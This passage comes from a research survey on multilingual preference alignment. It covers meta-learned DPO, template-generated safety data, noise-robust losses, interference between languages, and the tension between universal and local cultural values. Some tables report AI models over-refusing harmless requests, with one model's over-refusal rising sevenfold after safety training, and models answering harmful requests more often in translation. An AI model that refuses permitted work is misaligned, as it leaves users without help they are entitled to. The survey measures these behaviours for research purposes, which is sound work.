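1. Choose some languages that have plenty of preference pairs.
2. For each language $\ell$, take a few pairs, compute the DPO loss $L_\ell$ and make a trial update from the common starting point $\theta$, which gives $\theta_\ell = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_\ell(\theta)$.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted model $\theta_\ell$ on new pairs in the same language.
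4. Move $\theta$ in the direction that lowers these losses on average, and discard the adapted copies.

The aim is to minimise the loss after adaptation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[L_\ell\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_\ell(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

For a new language, the developer then runs ordinary DPO from $\theta$ on whatever pairs are available. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the trial update, which makes the method ordinary joint training on all the languages.

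Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$. In language A the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and in language B it is $2(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at 8, closer to B's best value because B's loss is steeper. But with a step size of $\alpha = 0.2$, a single update on B's loss covers 80% of the distance to B's best value, while a single update on A's loss covers only 20% of the distance to A's. The best starting point for one update is therefore 2, closer to A's best value. From there, the two losses after one update add up to 6.4, compared with 20.8 from joint training's starting point. Lin and colleagues use a first-order approximation that needs less computation. In this example it would settle at 5 and reach a total of 10.

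A second version, MAML-RLHF, finds a starting point for the reward model instead. The developer adapts the reward model to the new language and then trains the chat model against it with reinforcement learning.

### How much target-language data meta-learning saves

The researchers tested both versions on Gemma 3 270M and BLOOM 7.1B. In the main experiments, they meta-trained each model on four of five Romance languages, with 12,000 preference pairs per language for DPO, and then adapted it to the fifth. The table shows average win rates against the untrained model in French, Catalan and Romanian. Joint training used the same data as MAML-DPO, including the pairs in the fifth language, while ordinary DPO used only those pairs.

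| Model | Pairs in the new language | MAML-DPO | Joint training, then DPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 100 | 72.4% | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 4,000 | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 40,000 | 79.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 100 | 59.5% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 8,000 | 65.5% | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 40,000 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 66.9% |

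With 100 pairs, MAML-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 16 points on Gemma and 6 on BLOOM. Much of that advantage came from having data in other languages, which joint training also used. MAML-DPO beat joint training by 7 points on Gemma, nearly all of it from Romanian, and by 3 on BLOOM. With 40,000 pairs, joint training beat MAML-DPO on BLOOM in all three languages.

Meta-learning helped more in unrelated languages. After meta-training on Romance languages, the researchers adapted Gemma to 100 pairs in each of Arabic, Indonesian, Kannada, Malayalam and Slovak. MAML-DPO beat joint training in all five, by 8 to 21 points. The paper's headline gain of 33.4 points is for Indonesian, where MAML-RLHF reached 82.1% and ordinary RLHF reached 48.7%.

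To test the effect of language distance, the researchers meta-trained BLOOM on three groups of four languages and then adapted it to 100 French pairs. One group was Romance, one was Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and one was Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The results overlapped within their margins of error, and the group with Vietnamese had the highest average. Distance therefore seems to have little effect on how much French can gain. A language that the model knows less well than French might depend more on close relatives.

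High win rates do not mean that the answers are good, because the comparison is with an untrained model. In the paper's printed example, that model answered a Romanian question in English. The answer after MAML-DPO was mostly in Romanian and closer to the topic, but it had malformed phrases and repetition. A reward model trained on the same preference dataset judged all the comparisons, so it may favour that dataset's style.

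The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that the reward, or the logarithm of the model's probability for a response up to a normalising term, is a linear function of fixed features. The training pairs must vary in every direction of those features, and the languages' gradients must not differ too much, with a variance of at most $s^2$. For DPO, the reference model's preference between the two responses must also be bounded. If the trial updates are small enough, the distance between the starting point that training finds, $\hat\theta$, and the ideal one, $\theta^*$, satisfies

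$$\lVert \theta^* - \hat\theta \rVert \leq \frac{2\alpha s}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the overall loss curves around its minimum. Neural networks do not meet the linearity assumption. The bound also concerns only the search for the best common starting point. A further result, that MAML-DPO adapts faster than joint training, requires a condition on how the languages' individual optima are arranged.

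### Safety examples from templates

All these methods need suitable training data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced safety data for many languages from a small number of English examples.

The method starts with a harmful English request and replaces the words that make it harmful with a labelled blank. A language model translates this template and then fills in the blank in the target language. Harmful words in the blank produce a request that the chat model should decline, and harmless words produce a similar request that it should answer. Another set of requests refers to local groups, events or institutions. Other models check the templates and the finished requests.

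The researchers produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. They built a separate test set from 200 other requests in 60 languages. In a small study covering 11 languages, safety experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of what the test counts as over-refusal may be reasonable caution.

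On the test set, English results alone are a poor guide to behaviour in other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B answered none of the original English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama 3.3 70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% after translation.

The researchers then trained several smaller chat models on refusals and helpful answers from the new dataset, mixed with general instructions. They next applied DPO to pairs of the trained models' own responses. The table shows results before training and after both stages.

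| Model | Unsafe answers, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After | Mathematics, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 80.2% | 72.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% |

Unsafe answers fell in every model. Over-refusal also fell in both Apertus models, so their improvement in safety did not come just from declining more often. Olmo's improvement did come partly from declining more often, since its over-refusal rose sevenfold. All four models lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics, which the paper suggests may reflect the quality of the general instructions in the training mix.

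The test requests come from the same kind of template as the training data, so they may overstate the improvement. On a separate set of safety prompts from the Aya project, the four models started with unsafe-answer rates of at most 2.1%, which left little room for improvement. On a multilingual toxicity test, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

The training also made models safer in languages outside the 44, by nearly as much as in the training languages. That suggests the models learned something more general than a set of refusals in particular languages. The main results do not include a model trained on the English examples alone, so it is unclear how much the other 43 languages contributed.

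### Giving noisy pairs a different weight

Preference pairs in languages other than English often contain errors, many of them from machine translation. Errors can also arise when a method chooses the best and worst answers by comparing them with the model's English answer, which can itself be poor (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, *CM-Align*). Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, tried to make training less sensitive to these errors.

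They also used cleaner data. Each pair consists of a machine translation and a version that a person corrected, with the corrected version as the preferred response. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. Their method, confidence-aware preference optimization, has no reference model and adds a ratio to the usual difference in log-probabilities:

$$L_{\text{CAPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

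The argument for a ratio is that the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. If a tokenizer splits a sentence into twice as many tokens in Nepali as in another language and both log-probabilities double, their difference also doubles, but their ratio stays the same.

The paper describes the ratio as a measure of confidence that increases when the model clearly prefers the better response. However, log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio as printed decreases instead. For example, if both responses have a log-probability of −120, the ratio is 1, but it falls to 0.83 if the better response's log-probability rises to −100.

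For most pairs the ratio is probably close to 1, so with the paper's $\alpha = 2$ it mainly adds about 2 inside the sigmoid. For two equally likely responses, this addition alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The lower training loss that Pokharel and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence of better learning.

Although the training contained only translation tasks, the results on other tasks are modestly positive. On the multilingual version of MT-Bench, CAPO raised the average score from 7.03 to 7.40, while DPO reached only 7.09. The gain was about 0.4 points both in the four languages in the training data and in the three that were not (French, Japanese and Spanish). However, the score in German, one of the training languages, fell from 7.43 to 7.07. With only 80 test prompts per language, such changes are uncertain. The reason for the gains is also uncertain, because the formula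 does not behave as the paper describes.

### What each method requires

The methods differ mostly in what a developer needs to have at the start.

| Method | Data needed | Results in unseen languages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language imbalance rewarding | 1,000 prompts, translated into each language | Gains in Chinese conversation and in mathematics in five languages | The model writes and translates all the answers, in two rounds |
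| Consistency loss | Preference pairs in one language and translated prompts | Reported improvement in safety | The model processes every translation of each prompt |
| MAML-DPO | Thousands of pairs in each of several languages, then about 100 in the new one | Clear gains after adaptation, but no test without it | 23 hours on one H200 processor for BLOOM 7.1B, then half an hour per new language |
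| Templates | 2,500 harmful English requests | Safety gains close to those in the training languages | Large models generate and check over a million prompts |
| CAPO | 800 human-corrected translations | Gains of about 0.4 out of 10 in conversation | Human correction, then one short training run |

On this evidence, the consistency loss is the best option for a language with no preference data, provided that a translation system can handle the prompts and that tests on harmless requests go well. MAML-DPO is better suited to a language in which people can compare a hundred pairs of answers. The two results are not directly comparable, because one study measured safety and the other measured general helpfulness.

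### When languages get in each other's way

Adding languages can also make a model worse in some of them. This effect, known as interference, can arise because all the languages share the same weights. Suppose changing two of the weights by (1, 0) would improve performance in language A, while changing them by (−3, 1) would improve it in language B. Joint training applies the average, (−1, 0.5), which moves the first weight in the wrong direction for A.

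Training on several languages together sometimes makes a model worse in English. Bu and colleagues compared their method with two others, MPO and SDRRL, that train the target languages more directly. Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe-answer rate in English rose from 6.7% to 18.9% with MPO and to 42.8% with SDRRL, which trains on translations of the model's English answers. But Zhao and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B safer in English with MPO.

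Adding data from other languages can also hurt the language it is meant to help. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma's reward model jointly on Romance languages before adapting it to Indonesian, the chat model's win rate was 44.2%, compared with 48.7% without the Romance data. With 8,000 French pairs, BLOOM's win rate was 56.9% after joint training and 64.9% after ordinary DPO. But with 40,000 pairs, joint training was 6 points ahead in French, so the deficit with 8,000 may have been partly chance.

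Larger models may be harmed less because they have more capacity to handle languages separately. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, adding eleven languages to the English refusal data helped the 70B model but not the 8B one, although language switching may have distorted the 8B result.

Languages trained together do not usually interfere with one another. Training on Dang and colleagues' mixture of five languages improved helpfulness in 18 others, with no sign of interference. But an average across languages can hide interference, so a developer needs to see the result for each language, ideally from several training runs.

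As one remedy, Lin and colleagues point to *ConGrad* (2026), which changes the joint training itself by filtering out gradients that conflict between languages. MAML-DPO avoids part of the problem because its starting point only has to be a short distance from a good model for each language, rather than serve every language well itself. However, each new language gets its own adapted version of the model, and the reported win rates do not measure how well that version still works in the other languages.

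## Preferences that differ between languages and cultures

The methods in the last two sections mostly treat differences between a model's behaviour in English and in other languages as faults to correct. This is right when the model declines a dangerous request only in English. But people in different places can reasonably want different answers to the same question, and a model that behaves identically everywhere will then give some of them the wrong answer.

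### The case for copying English alignment

A good answer usually stays good in translation. Wu and colleagues rely on this when they reuse reward models across languages, and their results support it for summaries, where reward models trained in other languages did as well as those trained in the target language. Summaries are an easy case, though, because their quality depends mostly on accuracy and clarity, which matter to readers everywhere. For safety, Zhao and colleagues defend MPO's use of English as the standard by arguing that safety rules are universal. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to poison a relative whether the request is in Swahili or English.

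Another, practical reason is that local judgements are scarce and expensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset contains no comparisons outside English, and that only 1% of those in PRISM, a dataset designed to capture diverse opinions, are in other languages. Zhang and colleagues paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour to build their own multilingual dataset. Even less data is available for smaller languages. For *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026) had 203 labelled questions about Sri Lankan values for training.

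### Two questions in Korean

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, contrast a question that has the same answer in every language, such as what percentage of the body is water, with one that does not, such as what the emergency number is. The number is 911 in the United States and 119 for an ambulance in South Korea.

Language imbalance rewarding would prefer a translation of the model's English answer to its own answer in the other language, whether or not the correct answer depends on the country. If the model says in English that the body is about 60% water but says 80% in Korean, this preference improves its Korean answer. But if it gives 911 as the emergency number in English and 119 in Korean, DPO trains it to give Korean users an American number, even though the English answer is correct and the translation is perfect.

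### Training on global and local harms

Recognising that a request is harmful can also take local knowledge. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish to write about 900 harmful requests in each language and label each one as global or local. People anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as a question about suicide methods, while recognising a local harm takes some knowledge of a culture or its history. One Filipino request was for reasons why the Badjao, an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out, should not be educated.

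The annotators labelled 34% of the 7,419 requests as local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. They chose what to write about, so the range may reflect how they understood the task as much as any difference between cultures.

The researchers then trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in six of the languages, leaving out Filipino and Serbian. They took 50 global and 50 local requests per language and had Command R+ write variations on them. Command R+ and a larger Aya model answered each one, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. These safety pairs made up 15% of the main training mix, and general-purpose preference pairs made up the rest. Of two other mixes, one contained only safety data and the other contained none. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, followed in some versions by DPO.

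With the main mix, DPO reduced harmful answers by 55% on a translated set of requests, and the trained model won 71% of general comparisons with the original. To test transfer between the two kinds of harm, the researchers also trained models on global or local safety examples alone. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the annotators' requests. (The starting rates are worked back from the reported reductions.)

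| Requests tested | Method | Before | Global examples only | Local examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Supervised fine-tuning | 26% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Local | DPO added | 26% | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Global | Supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Global | DPO added | 36% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of either kind of harm clearly reduced the other. Global examples removed more than half of the harmful answers to local requests, almost as many as the combined data did. Local examples alone gave the best results under DPO, even on global requests. This is odd because the combined data also included local examples, and under supervised fine-tuning the three training sets differed by less than two points. It would take repeated training runs to show whether local examples are really more effective.

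Harmful answers to French requests fell by 32% overall, but harmful answers to local French requests increased.

GPT-4 judged all of these answers and missed many harmful ones. When native speakers rated a sample, they found 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. After DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. The proportional improvement is similar by either measure, at 46% and 53%, but by the human ratings almost a third of the answers were still harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues combine the human ratings for both kinds of request, so the ratings don't show whether GPT-4 missed mostly local harms. If it did, the rates for local requests in the table are too low.

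### Whether a local harm needs a local rule

The Badjao example suggests a good reply for people who think safety rules are universal. It breaks the rule that a model should not argue for denying an ethnic group an education, and that rule applies in every country. Only the fact that the Badjao are an ethnic group is local. On this view, a model needs more knowledge of the Philippines but not different principles, and transfer from global to local harms is expected. Universal rules can also protect minorities, because a model trained to follow majority opinion in each country could do the most harm to groups that the majority dislikes.

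Supporters of local alignment can accept most of this and still object to copying English. A rule against insults only works once someone has decided which words are insulting, and a model's English behaviour contains little of that information. The increase in French local harms shows that safety training does not automatically supply it. Supporters can also question the origin of the supposedly universal rules. In Aakanksha and colleagues' data, native speakers wrote the original requests, but GPT-4 chose the better answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to avoid local harms, but not that Filipino or Arabic speakers would have chosen the same answers.

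People also disagree about the rules themselves. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts public issues by whether they matter globally or only in one region, and by whether the people concerned broadly agree. A good answer has to hold to the consensus where there is one, and otherwise has to present the missing perspectives, avoid pushing one side, and respect local law and feeling. This division is sensible because it lets a model be firm about violence and even-handed about, say, a disputed election. But in a country that bans a minority opinion, a model cannot both present all the perspectives and follow the law.

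### Facts gained and local answers lost

Han and colleagues measured what happens to local answers when training brings a model's languages closer together. ("Alignment" in their title has the translation researchers' meaning.) They started with the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B and tested it in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Indonesian, Korean and Spanish. For universal knowledge they used the academic questions of Global MMLU. For local knowledge they used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries, but removed phrases such as "in Greece", so that only the language indicated which country was meant. If $A$ is the share of correct answers, the two measures are

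$$\text{transfer} = A^{\text{universal}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{universal}}_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{localization} = A^{\text{local}}_{\text{after}} - A^{\text{local}}_{\text{before}}$$

A negative localization score is what they call cultural erasure.

The study compared four methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 English conversations translated into the six languages. The second added a loss that makes the representations of translations more similar in the middle layers. The third, CLO, uses a DPO-style loss to train the model to prefer answers in the user's language. The fourth steered the model's internal states towards English without any training.

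All four methods improved universal knowledge on average but made local answers worse. The middle-layer loss raised universal knowledge the most, by 2.3 points, followed by CLO at 1.9. CLO also reduced local knowledge the most, by 3.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised universal knowledge by 0.9 points and reduced local knowledge the least. It used the same translated conversations as CLO, so CLO's larger drop in local knowledge must come from its objective. The translations may still explain part of the drop under both methods, since conversations written in English keep their content when translated, and the comparison included no training data written by native speakers.

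About 40% of the local questions included a wrong answer that would be correct in the United States or Britain. As training progressed, the models chose that answer more often for questions in languages other than English, which is consistent with the idea that they were drifting towards English.

### Restoring local answers by steering

To recover the local answers, Han and colleagues computed a second direction, the average difference between the internal states for questions that name a country and the same questions without it. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned model at layer 20 of 48 raised its local accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1%, but slightly lowered its universal accuracy. At layer 28, the local direction was closer to being at right angles to the English one, and adding it improved local answers without this cost. Their remedy, surgical steering, therefore uses both:

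$$\tilde h_{20} = h_{20} + \gamma v^{\text{English}}, \qquad \tilde h_{28} = h_{28} + \gamma v^{\text{local}}$$

where $h$ is the internal state at the given layer and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls the strength. This gave more transfer than English steering alone and also improved local answers. It reduced the choice of American and British options by up to 4%.

Steering helped less in the models trained with CLO and the middle-layer loss than in the others, and none of the trained models returned to the original model's level of English bias. Han and colleagues conclude that training irreversibly destroys some cultural knowledge. The evidence shows only that this kind of steering does not restore it, and a few native examples might restore it. The local direction comes from questions that name a country, so a developer who knows where a user lives could also try naming the country in the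 prompt.

### What native judgements add

Training on local people's judgements is a more direct way to get local answers. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 culture questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, on topics such as etiquette, proverbs and everyday habits that locals take for granted. Nine native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers became preference pairs for DPO.

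The table shows the average scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave to answers on new cultural questions. The middle column gives the best result from translated or general-purpose preference datasets, most of which were larger.

| Model and language | Before | Best general preference data | Native cultural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabic | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 |
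| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Japanese | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.98 |

Training on native preferences worked best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and language tested. For Gemma in Chinese, all three general datasets made the answers worse. However, the native data was about culture, like the test, and the general data mostly was not, so the advantage could come from the subject of the questions rather than from who judged the answers. Having GPT-4o choose between the same answers to the same questions would separate these two effects.

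The benefit also depended on what the model already knew. Mistral 7B, which began with scores between 2 and 4, hardly improved. When Guo and colleagues kept the number of pairs fixed, training only on questions about foreign cultures lowered Llama's scores on the local culture, but an equal mix of foreign and local questions did better than local questions alone. This suggests that transfer can improve even a model's knowledge of a single culture.

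### How much people differ

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, to test whether people within a country want the same kind of answer and people in different countries want different kinds. If so, a developer could train for each country's preference. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four replies to each. For most requests, the replies differed along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, or security versus self-expression. For example, one reply to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. Secular choices counted as 1, balanced ones as 0.5 and traditional ones as 0, and each person's score was the average.

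In all five countries, scores were centred near the balanced point but spread widely, with many people in every combination of the two values. Knowing a user's country therefore leaves a lot unknown about what that user wants. The spread is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each score rests on few choices. A person who made seven choices on one dimension, picking at random among the three kinds of reply, would have about an even chance of scoring more than 0.1 from the centre. The countries' averages could still differ despite the wide variation within each country.

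Smaller studies also found disagreement among people from the same country. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), three annotators from each of four countries compared answers written for children, and the paper concludes from their disagreements that no country had a single cultural standard. Guo and colleagues' raters, by contrast, agreed closely with a second group of native speakers. They may have agreed because they were rating how well answers fitted known customs, or because the answers came from nine models of very different quality, which makes the bad ones easy to spot.

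People do not always prefer writing from their own culture, either. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), speakers of 14 languages chose between morals for short stories and consistently preferred those written by language models to those written by people, including people from their own culture.

The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than the human participants did. In English, nearly all the models' replies favoured secular values and self-expression, while only 41% of the participants' scores fell in that range. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and security-minded replies. So the values in a model's English replies carry over only partly to other languages.

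This uniformity causes a problem for preference training in any language. In 60% to 80% of cases, four replies from the same model included none that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured security. An annotator who wants such a reply cannot choose it, so the data will not record that preference. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four replies with diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. Fine-tuning on such sets could steer a model towards any of the four values, with win rates of around 70% to 90%, whereas ordinary sets left win rates close to chance. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, with 66% of the comparisons outside English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement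 instead of averaging it away.

### Models as judges of local values

Developers could try to avoid this expense by asking a model what people in each country would think. Chen and colleagues had Gemini play people from ten countries and judge 500 answers. Its judgements for any two countries matched less than 90% of the time, and for some pairs, such as Germany and Russia, less than 70%. These figures are based on Gemini's picture of the countries, which may exaggerate their differences, and the method treats everyone in a country as having the same opinion.

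Their main benchmark does use native speakers, who judged 4,750 answers in 14 languages. Two people judged each answer and a third settled disagreements. The researchers replaced any item on which the first two could not be reconciled, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often speakers of one language disagree. Ten leading models matched the remaining judgements 69% to 76% of the time when given only a definition, and 74% to 83% with a detailed checklist. The checklist also changed the kind of error. With it, GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the inappropriate answers, up from 58%, but approved only 37% of the acceptable ones, down from 92%. A developer who used GPT-5.2 with the checklist to filter training data would lose most of the acceptable answers.

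### One language, several countries

Much of this research uses language as a stand-in for country. Han and colleagues counted Spain's answers as correct for Spanish, so a model that gave a Mexican user the right answer for Mexico would lose points. For example, the emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. English-speaking countries also differ, with 999 in Britain and 000 in Australia. A model that infers the country from the language will often be wrong. When a user asks for an emergency number, the safe course is to give the numbers for several countries or ask where the user is.

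A model can be adapted to a country's culture without a change of language. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained seven small models on simulated conversations set in Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico. They then had the models answer survey questions as people from those countries. Six of the seven came closer, on average, to real respondents' answers, though some only slightly. A larger model wrote the conversations, so they could contain its stereotypes.

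Kotalawala and Jayatilleke likewise adapted their instructions to each country in a system for judging values in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. One set of add-on weights trained on data from all three countries scored 87.3% on the Sri Lankan questions, compared with 83.4% for weights trained on Sri Lankan data alone. This suggests that a model can learn from other countries' data without adopting their values, although the training was supervised fine-tuning and Sinhala is spoken mainly in one country. Five people had answered each Indonesian question, and training on all five votes instead of the majority answer raised accuracy on those questions from 65.1% to 68.9%.

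No experiment described here separates the effect of language on people's preferences from that of country. The Indian part of Zhang and colleagues' survey comes close, because participants could read the requests in Hindi or English. If Indians reading English chose like Indians reading Hindi, and unlike Americans, country would matter more than language. But Indians who read English may differ from those who read Hindi in education and income, so a fair test would assign the language at random to people who read both. It would also need to keep the tone constant, since Sattigeri found that rewording Hindi prompts changed a model's answers more than literal translation did.
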